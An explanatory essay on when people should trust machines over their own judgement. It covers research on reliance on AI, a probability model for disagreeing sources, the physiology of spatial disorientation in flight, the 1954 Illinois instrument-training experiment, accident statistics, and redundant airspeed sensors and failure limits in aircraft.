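# When People Should Be Trained to Trust Machines over Their Own Senses

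## Instruments, senses and what it means to defer

People use machines for measurements, warnings and advice, and sometimes a machine's output contradicts what its user sees, feels or thinks. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied for decades how people respond. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley that contrasts misuse, when people rely on a machine too much, with disuse, when they ignore one that would have helped.

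Flight instructors worry a great deal about disuse, meaning pilots' failure to rely on their instruments. A pilot in cloud, with no visible horizon, can have a strong feeling of turning while the instruments show level flight. In its safety brochure *Spatial Disorientation* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration tells that pilot to have confidence in the instruments and "ignore all conflicting signals your body gives you". It adds that accidents usually result from a pilot's indecision about relying on the instruments.

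Users of AI systems hear something close to the opposite. In November 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in a BBC interview that people should not "blindly trust" what AI tools tell them, because the models make errors (*Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*). Later research gives the warning some support. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave them false information.

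Each piece of advice comes with a condition. The FAA brochure also tells pilots to test their flight instruments before every flight, and Pichai urged people to use AI tools "for what they're good at". Stating these conditions exactly requires some defined terms.

### Terms

*Deference* means adopting a machine's output in place of one's own judgement when the two disagree. A driver who feels sure that the next exit is the right one, but stays on the motorway because the satnav shows the one after, defers to the satnav. Experimenters have not always required such a disagreement when measuring reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI. Ten used an older scheme that counts people as over-relying whenever they end up with the machine's wrong answer, even if they had already reached it alone. Another ten used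 a 2023 scheme that excludes such cases and measures what people do after an initial disagreement.

A machine has *warranted authority* when good evidence supports following it over one's own judgement in the kind of situation at hand. A meat thermometer that has read correctly in both ice water and boiling water has warranted authority over a cook's fingertip. The evidence comes before the outcome, so a cook can be right to follow the thermometer and still, in rare cases, serve raw chicken. This differs from what Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. An experimenter can score people that way using an answer key, which the cook doesn't have.

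A machine's *operating domain* is the range of conditions in which people have tested it and found it reliable. A bathroom scale that works well on tiles may be useless on thick carpet.

An *undercutting defeater* is evidence that a source is unreliable in the circumstances, which removes its support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Suppose an outdoor thermometer reads 30 degrees, and its owner then notices that it is in direct sun. The reading is no longer good evidence of the air temperature, though the air may well be at 30 degrees. Frost on the lawn would be a *rebutting defeater*, which is evidence against the claim itself. The distinction comes from John Pollock, and McGrath explains that a rebutter counts against the proposition, while an undercutter counts against the connection between the proposition and its ground. Kelp's *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*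 gives the example of a surface that looks red under red light. The viewer learns that eyesight is inadequate for judging its colour, but doesn't learn what colour it is. Similarly, a pilot who learns that bodily sensations are unreliable in cloud still needs another source to find out whether the aircraft is turning.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence for its reliability supports. A writer shows the bias if they know that a spelling checker is poor with names but let it settle the spelling of names anyway. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The first definition is a little stricter. Somebody who leaves a pocket calculator's sums unchecked has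 also replaced vigilance with a machine, but they don't show the bias under the first definition, because the calculator's record supports trusting it.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that the bias can cause. A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong advice when other available information already contradicts it or would have exposed it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The writer with the spelling checker makes a commission error by accepting its "correction" of a colleague's surname, and an omission error by sending a letter with "form" instead of "from" because no red line appeared.

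A *silent failure* occurs when a machine goes wrong but its output still looks normal. A wall clock that runs ten minutes slow looks just like an accurate one, whereas a digital clock with a blank display is obviously broken. Systems that learn from data can fail silently at the edge of their operating domain. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable diagnostic system may make a confident but wrong prediction that the risk of cancer is low when a case is unlike its training data. Nothing on the screen shows that the evidence for the system's reliability doesn't cover that case.

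A *common-cause failure* is one fault or condition that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together. If two weather apps get their forecast from the same supplier, both showing sunshine gives hardly more assurance than one. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that individually reliable advisers can fail together even when none of them has malfunctioned.

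### Belief, rule and trained response

A person can defer to a machine by believing its output, by acting on it because a rule requires them to, or by acting on it by reflex. People who discuss trust in machines often don't distinguish between these.

Someone who reads minus five on a thermometer and concludes that it is freezing outside believes the machine. A hotel guest who is convinced that the alarm is a drill but walks down the stairs anyway is acting on the machine because of a rule. A driver who brakes at the tone of a parking sensor, before forming any view about what is behind the car, has a trained response.

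Research supports distinguishing trust from reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behavior and trust as a state of mind that only partly explains it, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may not highly trust a system but have to rely on it anyway. A questionnaire about trust would not detect that person's deference.

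Instrument flying requires belief, rules and training. FAA (2022), an article for instrument pilots, lists them separately as a mindset of trusting the instruments over misleading bodily cues, a solid mastery of rules and procedures, and physical flying skills that pilots train "hard — and often". In *Spatial Disorientation*, another FAA article, Duran tells pilots to rely on the instruments when making control inputs and to be patient until the false sensations fade. A pilot may therefore have to follow the instruments while still feeling a false turn. Pilots can also be trained to make a habit of checking before they act. *Treatment Of Spatial Disorientation*, from a US Army course, recommends delaying intuitive actions long enough to check the instruments or outside references.

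The three also need different justifications. To believe a reading, a person needs evidence that it is true this time. How that evidence should combine with the person's own reasons is disputed. On the preemption view, an authority's verdict replaces those reasons, while on the total evidence view, the person weighs everything together. A rule needs a better record than individual judgement across all the cases it covers. A hotel can therefore defend its evacuation rule while admitting that most alarms are false, and a guest who correctly thinks there is no fire can still rationally leave. Training to the point of reflex makes most sense where there is no time to think, but a familiar cue can set off the reflex in circumstances the training's designers did not foresee.

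### When two sources disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a machine and a person give different ones. Exactly one of them is right. Let m be the probability that the machine answers this kind of question correctly, and h the probability that the person does. If their errors are independent, the machine alone is right with probability m(1 − h), and the person alone is right with probability h(1 − m). These are the only two ways to disagree, so the probability that the machine is right, given that they disagree, is

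m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

In *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter in the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability, Laplace considered two witnesses who contradict each other about which ticket was drawn from an urn. When the urn holds only two tickets, his answer reduces to this formula. The denominator is the rate at which the two sources disagree. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, use the same expression for disagreement between a person and an AI model.

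| Machine's accuracy (m) | Person's accuracy (h) | How often they disagree | Machine right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 | about 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.42 | about 0.14 |

If the machine's accuracy, m, is 0.99 and the person's, h, is 0.80, then in a thousand questions there will be 198 that only the machine gets right and 8 that only the person gets right. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time overall is therefore right in only about 4 per cent of disagreements with this machine. If h is 0.50, the person's answers are guesses that carry no information, so the machine is right in disagreements as often as it is overall. If m is 0.60 and h is 0.90, anyone who sides with the machine in a disagreement will be wrong six times in seven.

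The calculation is easier in odds, because the odds in the machine's favour are its odds of being right divided by the person's. If the machine's odds are 99 to 1 and the person's are 4 to 1, the result is about 25 to 1 in the machine's favour. If the two are equally accurate, their testimonies cancel out, as Laplace observed.

The formula gives a probability but doesn't determine how to act on it. Even if there is only a 0.14 chance that a smoke alarm is right, that is a good reason to leave the building.

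Most of the difficulty lies in choosing m and h. They have to be the rates for the situation at hand, and a lifetime average can be badly off. Suppose a person is right 95 per cent of the time in nine situations out of ten and half the time in the tenth. Their average is about 0.9. If we put that average into the formula with m at 0.95, the machine is right in about two disagreements out of three. In the tenth situation, however, it is right in 95 per cent of them. The machine's average can mislead in the same way, since an impressive figure may come entirely from inside its operating domain. Sasahara and colleagues similarly point out that an AI model's average accuracy on a benchmark is not its accuracy on a particular question.

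A person's confidence doesn't measure h either. Amin and colleagues model people as keeping their own judgement whenever their confidence exceeds some threshold. That may be realistic, but it would lead a pilot with a vivid false sensation of turning to follow the sensation. A machine's stated confidence can help more, if it rises and falls with the machine's actual accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calculates the level of model confidence below which the person does better to keep their own answer and above which they do better to take the model's. By this analysis, a less accurate model can serve its user better than a more accurate one if its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

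The formula also assumes that both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose the machine, with m at 0.99, and the person, with h at 0.80, are checking patients for a condition that affects one in a thousand. The machine's output is yes and the person says no. Among a million patients, this disagreement will occur for 198 who have the condition and 7,992 who do not. The machine is therefore right in about 2 per cent of these disputes, whereas the simple formula gave 96. Laplace made the general point about witnesses, arguing that the more extraordinary the fact they report, the less their testimony can justify believing it. Multiplying the formula's odds by the prior odds, here 1 to 999, corrects the error.

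If a question has many possible answers, two witnesses can disagree and both be wrong, and Laplace's full formula includes this case. If two sources are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are spread over a great many answers, both are wrong in a quarter of their disagreements.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared human and AI decisions across ten datasets and found that people deciding on their own tended to make choices similar to the AI's when the AI was wrong. Some cases probably mislead everyone. If the accuracies are held fixed, shared errors strengthen the case for trusting the better source when the two disagree. In the example of a thousand questions, with m at 0.99 and h at 0.80, if shared errors raise the number both get wrong from 2 to 6, the machine alone is right in 194 cases and the person alone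 in 4. The machine is then right in 98 per cent of disagreements instead of 96.

The harm comes when the two sources agree, because they are then wrong about three times as often as before. The value of a *cross-check*, which means comparing a reading with another source that does not share its likely faults, therefore depends on how the second source might fail as well as on how good it is. The FAA brochure advises a pilot who begins to experience an illusion to hand control to the other pilot, since two pilots seldom have the same illusion at the same time.

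## Flying in cloud: why the body is wrong and what training changes

A pilot who ignores a feeling of turning overrides a sense that works well on the ground. In cloud, with no outside view, a pilot senses position mainly through the inner ear and pressure on the body, and in an aircraft both go wrong in predictable ways. Stott (2013), in *Orientation and disorientation in aviation*, points out that birds have much the same limits even though they evolved to fly: a hooded falcon will not fly, and London's pigeons stayed on the ground during the smogs before 1956.

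### Why a steady turn stops being felt

Each inner ear has three semicircular canals, set roughly at right angles to one another so that together they detect rotation in every direction. Each canal is a loop filled with fluid. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and presses on a flexible membrane, which bends hair cells and produces a nerve signal. *Vestibular Stimulus and Perceived Roll Tilt During Coordinated Turns in Aircraft* (Tribukait, Ström and colleagues, 2016) explains that this signal matches the speed of rotation well during the short head turns of everyday life.

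In a long turn the fluid catches up with the canal, the membrane springs back and the signal fades. This takes about 15 seconds according to AOPA's *Which Way Is Up?*, a primer from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The fading is roughly exponential. If an aircraft starts to turn at a rate ω and holds it, the signal after t seconds corresponds to a turn rate of

ω × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time constant, the time the signal takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. A time constant of about 5 seconds fits AOPA's figure. In a turn of 3 degrees per second, which takes an aircraft through a full circle in two minutes, the signal starts at 3 degrees per second and falls to 1.1 after 5 seconds, 0.4 after 10 and 0.15 after 15. The brain prolongs the sensation somewhat, but it still fades while the aircraft keeps turning.

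Stopping the turn produces a new error. The fluid has been moving with the canal, and it keeps moving when the canal stops turning, which bends the hair cells the other way. A pilot who levels the wings after half a minute of turning left at 3 degrees per second gets a signal of turning right at almost 3 degrees per second, though the aircraft is flying straight.

A pilot may not feel a very slow rotation. AOPA puts the threshold for sensing a roll at about 2 degrees per second, so an aircraft can drift into a bank of 20 or 30 degrees in 15 seconds without the pilot noticing.

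### Why acceleration feels like climbing

The inner ear's other motion sensors, the otolith organs, respond to gravity and to straight-line acceleration. In each organ, a jelly-like layer rests on hair cells and slides when the head tilts. The layer slides backwards when the head tips back, and also when the body accelerates forward. Both produce the same signal, and without other information the brain tends to treat the combined force of gravity and acceleration as gravity alone.

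A better inner ear would not help, because gravity and acceleration have the same effect on any mass inside a closed cabin. Stott notes that accelerometers would give the same indication as the otoliths, so a machine that determined "up" from accelerometers alone would be no more reliable in an accelerating aircraft than the pilot's own body. The artificial horizon, which shows whether the aircraft is banked or pitched, does better because it traditionally relies on a spinning gyroscope, which tends to keep its direction in space while the aircraft moves around it.

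The size of the error is easy to calculate. In a level aircraft that gains speed at a rate a, the seat pushes the pilot upwards against gravity, g, and forwards with the acceleration. The combined force is tilted back from the true vertical, and the aircraft seems to have its nose up by

apparent tilt = arctan(a/g)

With g at 9.8 m/s², an acceleration of 3 m/s², or about 11 km/h every second, gives an apparent tilt of about 17 degrees. Physiologists call this the *somatogravic illusion*. Slowing down makes the nose seem to drop.

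The illusion is most dangerous just after take-off on a dark night, and accidents of this kind became familiar during the Second World War. As the aircraft accelerates, the pilot feels that it is climbing too steeply and pushes the nose down. This strengthens the illusion, because it reduces the lift from the wings, and with it the upward push of the seat, while the engines push forward as before. If the upward push falls by a fifth in the example above, the apparent tilt rises from 17 degrees to 21. The pilot may then push the nose down harder and fly into the ground at a shallow angle some way beyond the runway. A go-around, in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, carries the same risk because it begins with a burst of power.

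The illusion can also leave the pilot feeling nothing unusual. If a distracted pilot lets the nose sink by 5 degrees without touching the throttle, gravity accelerates the aircraft along its path at about 0.85 m/s², which by the formula feels like 5 degrees nose-up. The real and apparent tilts cancel, so the aircraft seems level. Stott considers this a particular problem in helicopters, which must lower the nose to gain speed and so feel level whether or not they are accelerating.

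Banked turns hide a real tilt in a similar way. Pilots normally coordinate a turn by banking just enough that the combined force of gravity and turning acts straight down through the seat. The coffee in a passenger's cup stays level with the rim, and the otoliths give the signal for sitting upright, at any angle of bank. Only apparent weight changes. It grows as 1/cos(bank angle), so the pilot feels a tenth heavier at 25 degrees and twice as heavy at 60. In principle a pilot could work out the bank from this, but Tribukait, Bergsten and colleagues (2023) point out in *Visual measures of perceived roll tilt in pilots during coordinated flight* that the extra weight is the same in a left turn as in a right one.

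### What people feel in real turns

The otoliths can't register the bank, so any feeling of tilt has to come mostly from the canals, which respond as the aircraft rolls into the turn. The brain can estimate the angle by adding up that brief rotation, but then has to remember that angle. Researchers in Sweden have measured how well this works.

In 2016 Tribukait and colleagues took eight people with no flying experience up in a small propeller aircraft. Each sat in complete darkness except for a short glowing line, and used buttons to turn the line until it seemed parallel with the horizon. The pilot flew left turns of about 44 degrees of bank, each lasting around five minutes. At the start of a turn, the passengers felt an average bank of about 16 degrees, or 37 per cent of the true angle. In the last two minutes they felt about 7 degrees, or 17 per cent. Their memory of having rolled seems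 to fade with a time constant of one to two minutes, much more slowly than the signal from the semicircular canals.

The averages leave out two strange results. One man felt his first left turn as a turn to the right, and confirmed this after landing. One woman set the line 20 degrees off level before her first turn had begun, and did not respond to her second until it was fully established. Both had performed consistently in a centrifuge on the ground, so they were not simply careless with the buttons.

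Pilots do better but still make large errors. Tribukait and colleagues repeated the measurements in 2023 with eight Swedish fighter pilots, who each had 270 hours in a jet trainer. In turns with a true bank of 60 degrees, the pilots felt a bank of 43 degrees on average at first and 22.5 degrees a few minutes later. They varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees at the start of the turn, and each pilot's errors in the air resembled his errors in the centrifuge. A centrifuge study of twelve pilots by Brink, Keramidas and colleagues (2023), *Factors of significance for the ability of fighter pilots to visually indicate*, also found that they generally underestimated their tilt. These figures probably understate the errors of a pilot who drifts into a bank in cloud without warning, because the Swedish pilots knew beforehand that they would be turning left at between 1.5 and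 3 times normal weight.

In the formula for two sources that disagree, the pilot's accuracy, h, therefore falls sharply in the situations where the disagreement arises. After a minute or two in a gentle turn, most people would feel almost level, as they would in straight flight. Because the sensation is nearly the same in both cases, it is hardly evidence for either, and learning this gives the pilot an undercutting defeater for the feeling. The gyroscope can also fail, but for different reasons.

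### From a false sensation to a spiral dive

The mildest result is the *leans*. An aircraft rolls to one side too slowly for the pilot to feel, and the pilot notices on the instruments and levels the wings briskly. The inner ear's canals respond only to the correction, so the level aircraft now feels banked the other way, and some pilots lean in their seats to compensate. *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* (Kim and Kirollos, 2026) compiles surveys in which 92 per cent of respondents in Britain's Royal Air Force and 76 per cent in the US Air Force had experienced the leans. Stott doubts that the leans often cause accidents, because a pilot who notices the conflict and follows the instruments still knows which way up the aircraft is.

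The *graveyard spiral* begins the same way, but the pilot does not glance at the instruments. *180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954), a University of Illinois study, describes the sequence. A gust or a small imbalance starts a turn, which the pilot does not notice or does not correct. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the speed rises. The pilot notices the speed and pulls back on the controls, as anyone would to slow an aircraft diving with its wings level. In a steep bank, this tightens the turn instead. The nose drops further, the speed rises again and the pilot pulls harder.

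Even a pilot who drops out of the cloud and sees the ground may not survive, since the natural reaction is to pull up sharply, which can overload the wings. In an abrupt pull-up, the load as a multiple of normal weight is roughly the square of the ratio of entry speed to stalling speed. For the aircraft in the Illinois study, diving at 200 miles per hour with a stalling speed of 65, the load would be about nine times normal weight, but the manufacturer designed the structure to withstand at most 6.6 times.

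### The Illinois experiment

A foundation set up by AOPA asked for a short, cheap course that would let a pilot with no instrument training turn round and fly back out of cloud. To test one, Bryan and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers aged 19 to 60, none of whom had any instrument experience, real or simulated.

The researchers deliberately made the task hard. They chose a Beechcraft Bonanza, a fast single-engined aircraft that none of the volunteers had flown solo, and loaded it as tail-heavy as the rules allowed. They covered the artificial horizon, directional gyro and rate-of-climb indicator, leaving the airspeed indicator, altimeter, compass, engine gauges and a turn indicator, whose needle moves to one side when the aircraft turns. Amber windows and blue goggles together blocked the view outside but let the pilot see the panel.

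On the first flight, the instructor let each volunteer get used to the aircraft, then had him put on the goggles and try to fly straight and level any way he liked. Nineteen of the 20 went into a graveyard spiral. The other pulled the nose up so far that the instructor had to step in just before the aircraft stalled. The volunteers took between 20 seconds and 8 minutes to reach a dangerous condition, with a mean of 178 seconds. Seven lasted about a minute or less.

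Aviation folklore now often gives 178 seconds as the time any pilot can expect to live after losing sight of the horizon. AOPA traces the error to an FAA safety publication, which applied the result to pilots "with or without a current instrument rating". The experiment included no instrument-rated pilots, and it did not measure survival, since timing stopped when the instructor told the volunteer to lift the goggles and look. The average might have been quite different in another aircraft or with the artificial horizon uncovered. The finding that all 20 volunteers failed is more robust. If as many as 14 in 100 such pilots could have kept control, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance of all 20 failing.

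The volunteers then had four lessons, and two volunteers needed a fifth. They learned a procedure from a card fixed to the instrument panel. The pilot took both hands off the control wheel, lowered the landing gear to add drag, reduced power, set the trim to a mark that held a slow speed, and set the power to a mark that held height. Throughout, the pilot kept the turn needle centred using only the rudder pedals. Once the aircraft had settled, the pilot made a shallow turn onto the opposite compass heading and, if necessary, began a gentle descent.

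In the final test each volunteer did the whole procedure three times, and 59 of the 60 attempts succeeded. In the one failure, the pilot forgot to reset the power and lost height steadily until the instructor pointed it out about 100 feet above the ground. The volunteers spent an average of two hours and three minutes flying under the goggles, tests included.

The students' inner ears can't have changed much in two hours, and the instrument panel had not changed at all. The turn needle they used to save themselves in the last lesson was also in front of them in the first, when they flew into spirals. In between, they had learned which instrument to look at, what its movements meant and how to respond. Without that knowledge, a person gains little from an instrument, however willing they are to believe it.

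Bryan and colleagues had no comparison group and tested their volunteers straight after the course, with an instructor in the next seat. They did not check how much the volunteers remembered a year later or whether fewer of them crashed. Some pilots also objected that the course might tempt its graduates to fly into cloud on purpose. In response, the team added an exercise after the 20 cases were complete to teach students the method's limits. The student had to navigate to a particular place on instruments and would find that he couldn't.

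### Letting go, and reading the wrong dial

Taking the hands off the wheel was psychologically the hardest step on the card, and Bryan and colleagues considered it in many respects the most important. They thought an untrained pilot in cloud was as likely to move the controls the wrong way as the right way, while the aircraft would tend to return by itself to its trimmed speed. Pilots therefore had to stop acting on their own judgement and rely on the aircraft's built-in stability. That stability applied to pitch and speed but did not keep the wings level, so the pilot still had to work the rudder.

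After the test, the instructor invited each volunteer to try any idea for improving the procedure. Two thought they could smooth out the aircraft's slow pitching by keeping their hands on the wheel. Both pushed and pulled at the wrong moments, made the pitching worse and quickly let go again. They responded too late, which could have happened even if their inner ears had not misled them.

The same lag explains the other common accident the Illinois team described, the "roller coaster". Here the pilot does look at the instruments, but fixates on the airspeed indicator or the altimeter, the two most familiar from flying in clear weather. Suppose the airspeed is too low. The pilot lowers the nose, but the aircraft is heavy and takes time to speed up, so the airspeed still reads low and the pilot lowers the nose further. By the time the airspeed is right, the aircraft is diving steeply and still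 speeding up. The pilot then pulls the nose up too far, because the airspeed is just as slow to fall. The climbs and dives grow until the airframe breaks.

This can happen even when both dials are working. The airspeed indicator can show the correct speed while the pilot draws a wrong conclusion from it about where the nose is pointing. Telling that pilot to trust the instruments would make matters worse, because trusting and chasing the airspeed needle is what breaks the aircraft. Pilots can rely on an instrument only for what it measures, at the time it measures it, and they have to learn those limits for each dial.

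### How often disorientation kills

*Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents (2003–2021)*, by Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues (2025), is the most recent large count for private and other general aviation in the United States. It identified 367 fatal accidents involving disorientation, with 741 deaths, from official reports on fixed-wing aircraft over 19 years. These accidents made up 7.4 per cent of all fatal general aviation accidents, about half the 15.6 per cent share in the early 1970s. Within the period, however, the share rose gradually and peaked at 12.8 per cent in the final year. The annual numbers are small (9 accidents in 2016 and 29 in 2019), so a single year's share means little.

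In 161 of the accidents, the pilot had set out to fly by sight and ended up in cloud or other conditions that required instruments. Like the Illinois volunteers, most of these pilots (127) had no instrument rating. Many knew about the weather before they took off. But even a rating does not fully protect a pilot. An FAA article describes two weather accidents involving disorientation. Both pilots were instrument-rated and both aircraft had the necessary equipment, but it was uncertain how proficient the pilots still were.

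Baumgartner and colleagues also report that 94 per cent of the disorientation accidents they found were fatal, compared with 19 per cent of general aviation accidents overall. The 94 per cent figure is probably too high. Disorientation leaves no trace in the wreckage, and Baumgartner's team suggests that investigators may be more willing to cite it when no pilot survives to be interviewed. The lack of physical evidence can also make the count of fatal cases too low. Newman (2007), in *An overview of spatial disorientation as a factor in aviation accidents*, describes a light aircraft that flew into the sea off Queensland at night in 2004, killing the pilot. Investigators found the circumstances consistent with disorientation but could not establish it. The count can depend heavily on how an air force or agency treats such cases. In one Indian Air Force study, disorientation accounted for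 almost 8 per cent of fatal accidents when the researchers counted only proven cases, and about 18 per cent when they added probable ones.

Military figures are generally higher. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* cites an estimate of 20 to 38 per cent of fatal military accidents worldwide.

In the studies that Newman collected, a military pilot's chance of becoming disoriented at least once in a career was 90 to 100 per cent. Most episodes must therefore end safely, and nobody records them.

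Airliners and other transport aircraft have two trained pilots and better equipment, but disorientation accidents among them appear to be increasing. *Disoriented* (Werfelman, 2020) reports a study in which Richard Newman and Angus Rupert searched seven accident databases from 1980 to 2015 and found 94 disorientation events. Of these, 71 were fatal accidents, which killed more than 3,000 people. The number of events per year rose slightly while accidents of all kinds declined. The researchers could not calculate a rate without worldwide figures for flights or flight hours, so growth in air traffic may account for some of the rise. They also suggest that modern twin-engined jets contribute because they are light and powerful at the end of a long flight, so a go-around at full thrust produces a strong somatogravic illusion. Fifteen of the 94 events involved a loss of awareness during a go-around,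 and in 18 the primary flight instruments had failed.

### Why knowing about an illusion doesn't remove it

A pilot can understand all of this and still feel the false turn, because understanding it doesn't change how the fluid in the canals moves. Tribukait and colleagues report that one of the passengers in the 2016 Swedish study knew the force in the centrifuge was acting straight down through her seat, but could not avoid imagining herself leaning into a turn.

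According to Stott, looking outside dispels the leans at once, but looking at the artificial horizon usually doesn't. Stott's account of vision suggests that this is because people keep their balance mainly with peripheral vision, the wide view around the point they are looking at. An artificial horizon is a small symbol that the pilot has to read with central vision, while peripheral vision takes in a cockpit that seems perfectly still. The pilot then knows the aircraft's true attitude but doesn't feel it. AOPA describes a way to test the importance of peripheral vision at home. Standing on one foot is difficult while looking through a cardboard tube with one eye closed, and much easier with a fist in front of the open eye, which blocks the centre of the view and leaves the edges.

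Training therefore has to change what pilots do while the sensation continues. For *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, Dixon, Clark and Endsley (2026) asked 13 pilots, most very experienced, how they had responded to real episodes. The pilots said they turned to the instruments out of habit and ignored what they felt, then worked out what the aircraft was doing, and only then moved the controls. Eleven thought training had helped them recognise disorientation, but it seemed to have little direct effect on recovery, partly because courses teach a general recovery from unusual attitudes instead of a remedy for each illusion.

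### Whether the training works

The evidence from accidents is thin. The most encouraging figures come from the British Army, which began giving helicopter pilots in-flight demonstrations of disorientation in the early 1980s. Kim and Kirollos report that its rate of disorientation accidents fell by 72 per cent, from 2.04 per 100,000 flying hours in 1971–1982 to 0.57 in 1983–1993, but there was no comparison group. The army also fitted more flight instruments, which could have produced some of the improvement. It made more use of night-vision goggles too, which narrow the view and probably made such accidents more likely.

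In a review of 118 sources, Kim and Kirollos found that most of the other evidence consists of pilots' opinions of the training, which are generally favorable. Several armed forces assess its effect with a written exam, which can test whether a pilot knows what the leans are but not whether the pilot will look at the right dial in cloud.

Stott is more sceptical. He observes that military accidents as a whole have declined but those involving disorientation have not, and that in 85 per cent of the disorientation accidents the pilot never recognised the problem. Of the 79 airline events that Newman and Rupert could classify, 64 were also unrecognised. A pilot can follow the advice to trust instruments over the body only after noticing that the two disagree, and in most of these accidents the pilot apparently felt nothing wrong. Dixon and colleagues could interview only pilots who had survived,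 one of whom said that the length of an unrecognised episode depended directly on when he had last looked at the instruments.

Experts disagree about what to teach. Stott would spend less effort on machines that spin trainees to produce odd sensations, and more on ordinary simulators in which a realistic flight gradually becomes disorienting. Kim and Kirollos want better motion devices, and cite an experiment in which pilots trained with motion did better in recovery tests than pilots trained without it. But recovery tests mostly measure what pilots do once they know something is wrong. Given the accident figures, Stott seems to have the better case, since pilots have a greater need to make a habit of checking their instruments when everything feels normal. This is hard to rehearse because trainees in a disorientation lesson expect to be disoriented, as some of Dixon's pilots complained.

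The FAA has recently moved toward scenario-based training. After a fatal helicopter crash in 2020 that investigators attributed to disorientation, it recommended training that combines ground school, simulators and flight instruction, according to Business Aviation Insider's *FAA Recommends Spatial Disorientation Training for Business Aircraft Pilots* (2026). The exercises are meant to help pilots recognise and avoid the conditions in which disorientation occurs.

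## When aircraft sensors fail: redundancy, cross-checks and three accidents

A pilot who has learned to disregard a false feeling of turning depends entirely on the instruments, which can also fail. Aviation deals with this by testing each instrument regularly and comparing it in flight with others that work differently. The advice to trust the instruments therefore applies to the tested and cross-checked set rather than any one instrument.

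### Testing and scanning

For instrument flight in controlled airspace, US rules require the altimeter and the pipes that supply it with outside air pressure to have been tested within the past 24 months. VOR receivers, which show the aircraft's bearing from a radio beacon on the ground, need a check every 30 days. A pilot with two receivers may tune both to the same beacon and check that the bearings agree within 4 degrees. The rule lets the two receivers share an antenna, so this check can miss an antenna fault that shifts both bearings by the same amount.

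A test on the ground can't rule out a failure an hour later, so pilots keep comparing the instruments in flight. They move their eyes around the panel in a regular pattern, which instructors call the *scan*. This works because the instruments give overlapping information. If the artificial horizon shows level flight while the altimeter reading is falling and the airspeed is rising, the pilot has reason to doubt the artificial horizon.

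In many older light aircraft, a pump on the engine provides the suction that spins the gyroscope in the artificial horizon, while the turn indicator runs on electricity. If the pump fails, the gyroscope slows down and the display gradually tilts instead of going blank. A pilot who looks at nothing else will bank the aircraft to follow it. The turn indicator still works, so the pilot can spot the error by comparing the two. The pilot then covers the artificial horizon to avoid looking back at it and flies on the other instruments. Candidates for the US instrument rating have to fly an approach this way.

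Several dials can depend on the same source. In a typical light aircraft, the airspeed indicator, altimeter and climb indicator all sense outside pressure through the same small hole in the fuselage, so a piece of tape over that hole makes all three read incorrectly.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes how the Airbus A330 keeps its sources of speed data separate. The aircraft calculates its speed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a small forward-facing tube, measures the total pressure of the oncoming air, while other sensors measure the static pressure of the air around the fuselage. The A330 has three Pitot probes, each with its own heating controller and each supplying a separate speed system. The standby display takes its speed directly from the third probe's pressure, without using the main computers.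 A mechanic looks at the probes every day, and the crew does so before each flight. About every 21 months, mechanics also clean them with compressed air and test the heaters.

### Two sensors or three

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which. Airliners therefore alert the pilots when the captain's and copilot's readings disagree, and the pilots need a third source to tell which is right.

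With three sensors, a computer can outvote a faulty one. One simple method, *mid-value selection*, uses the middle reading of the three. If the sensors read 272, 270 and 97 knots, the middle value is 270, whereas the average would be 213. The computer doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor. But if two sensors are faulty and read 97 and 100 knots, the middle value is 100, even if the third correctly reads 270.

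The A330's flight control computers normally use the middle of the three airspeeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject them as well and switch to a simpler control mode called alternate law. They also switch if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

The switch to alternate law removes the A330's protection against stalls. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. In normal mode, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. In alternate law, the pilots have only a warning. The warning uses the highest valid reading from the three angle-of-attack sensors, whereas mid-value selection would ignore a single high one. This makes a missed stall less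 likely but causes more false alarms.

### How rare a failure has to be

Regulators require failures to be less likely the more harm they would do. US and European guidance for large aircraft gives approximate limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
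| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

For a catastrophic failure, no single fault may be enough to cause it, however unlikely that fault is.

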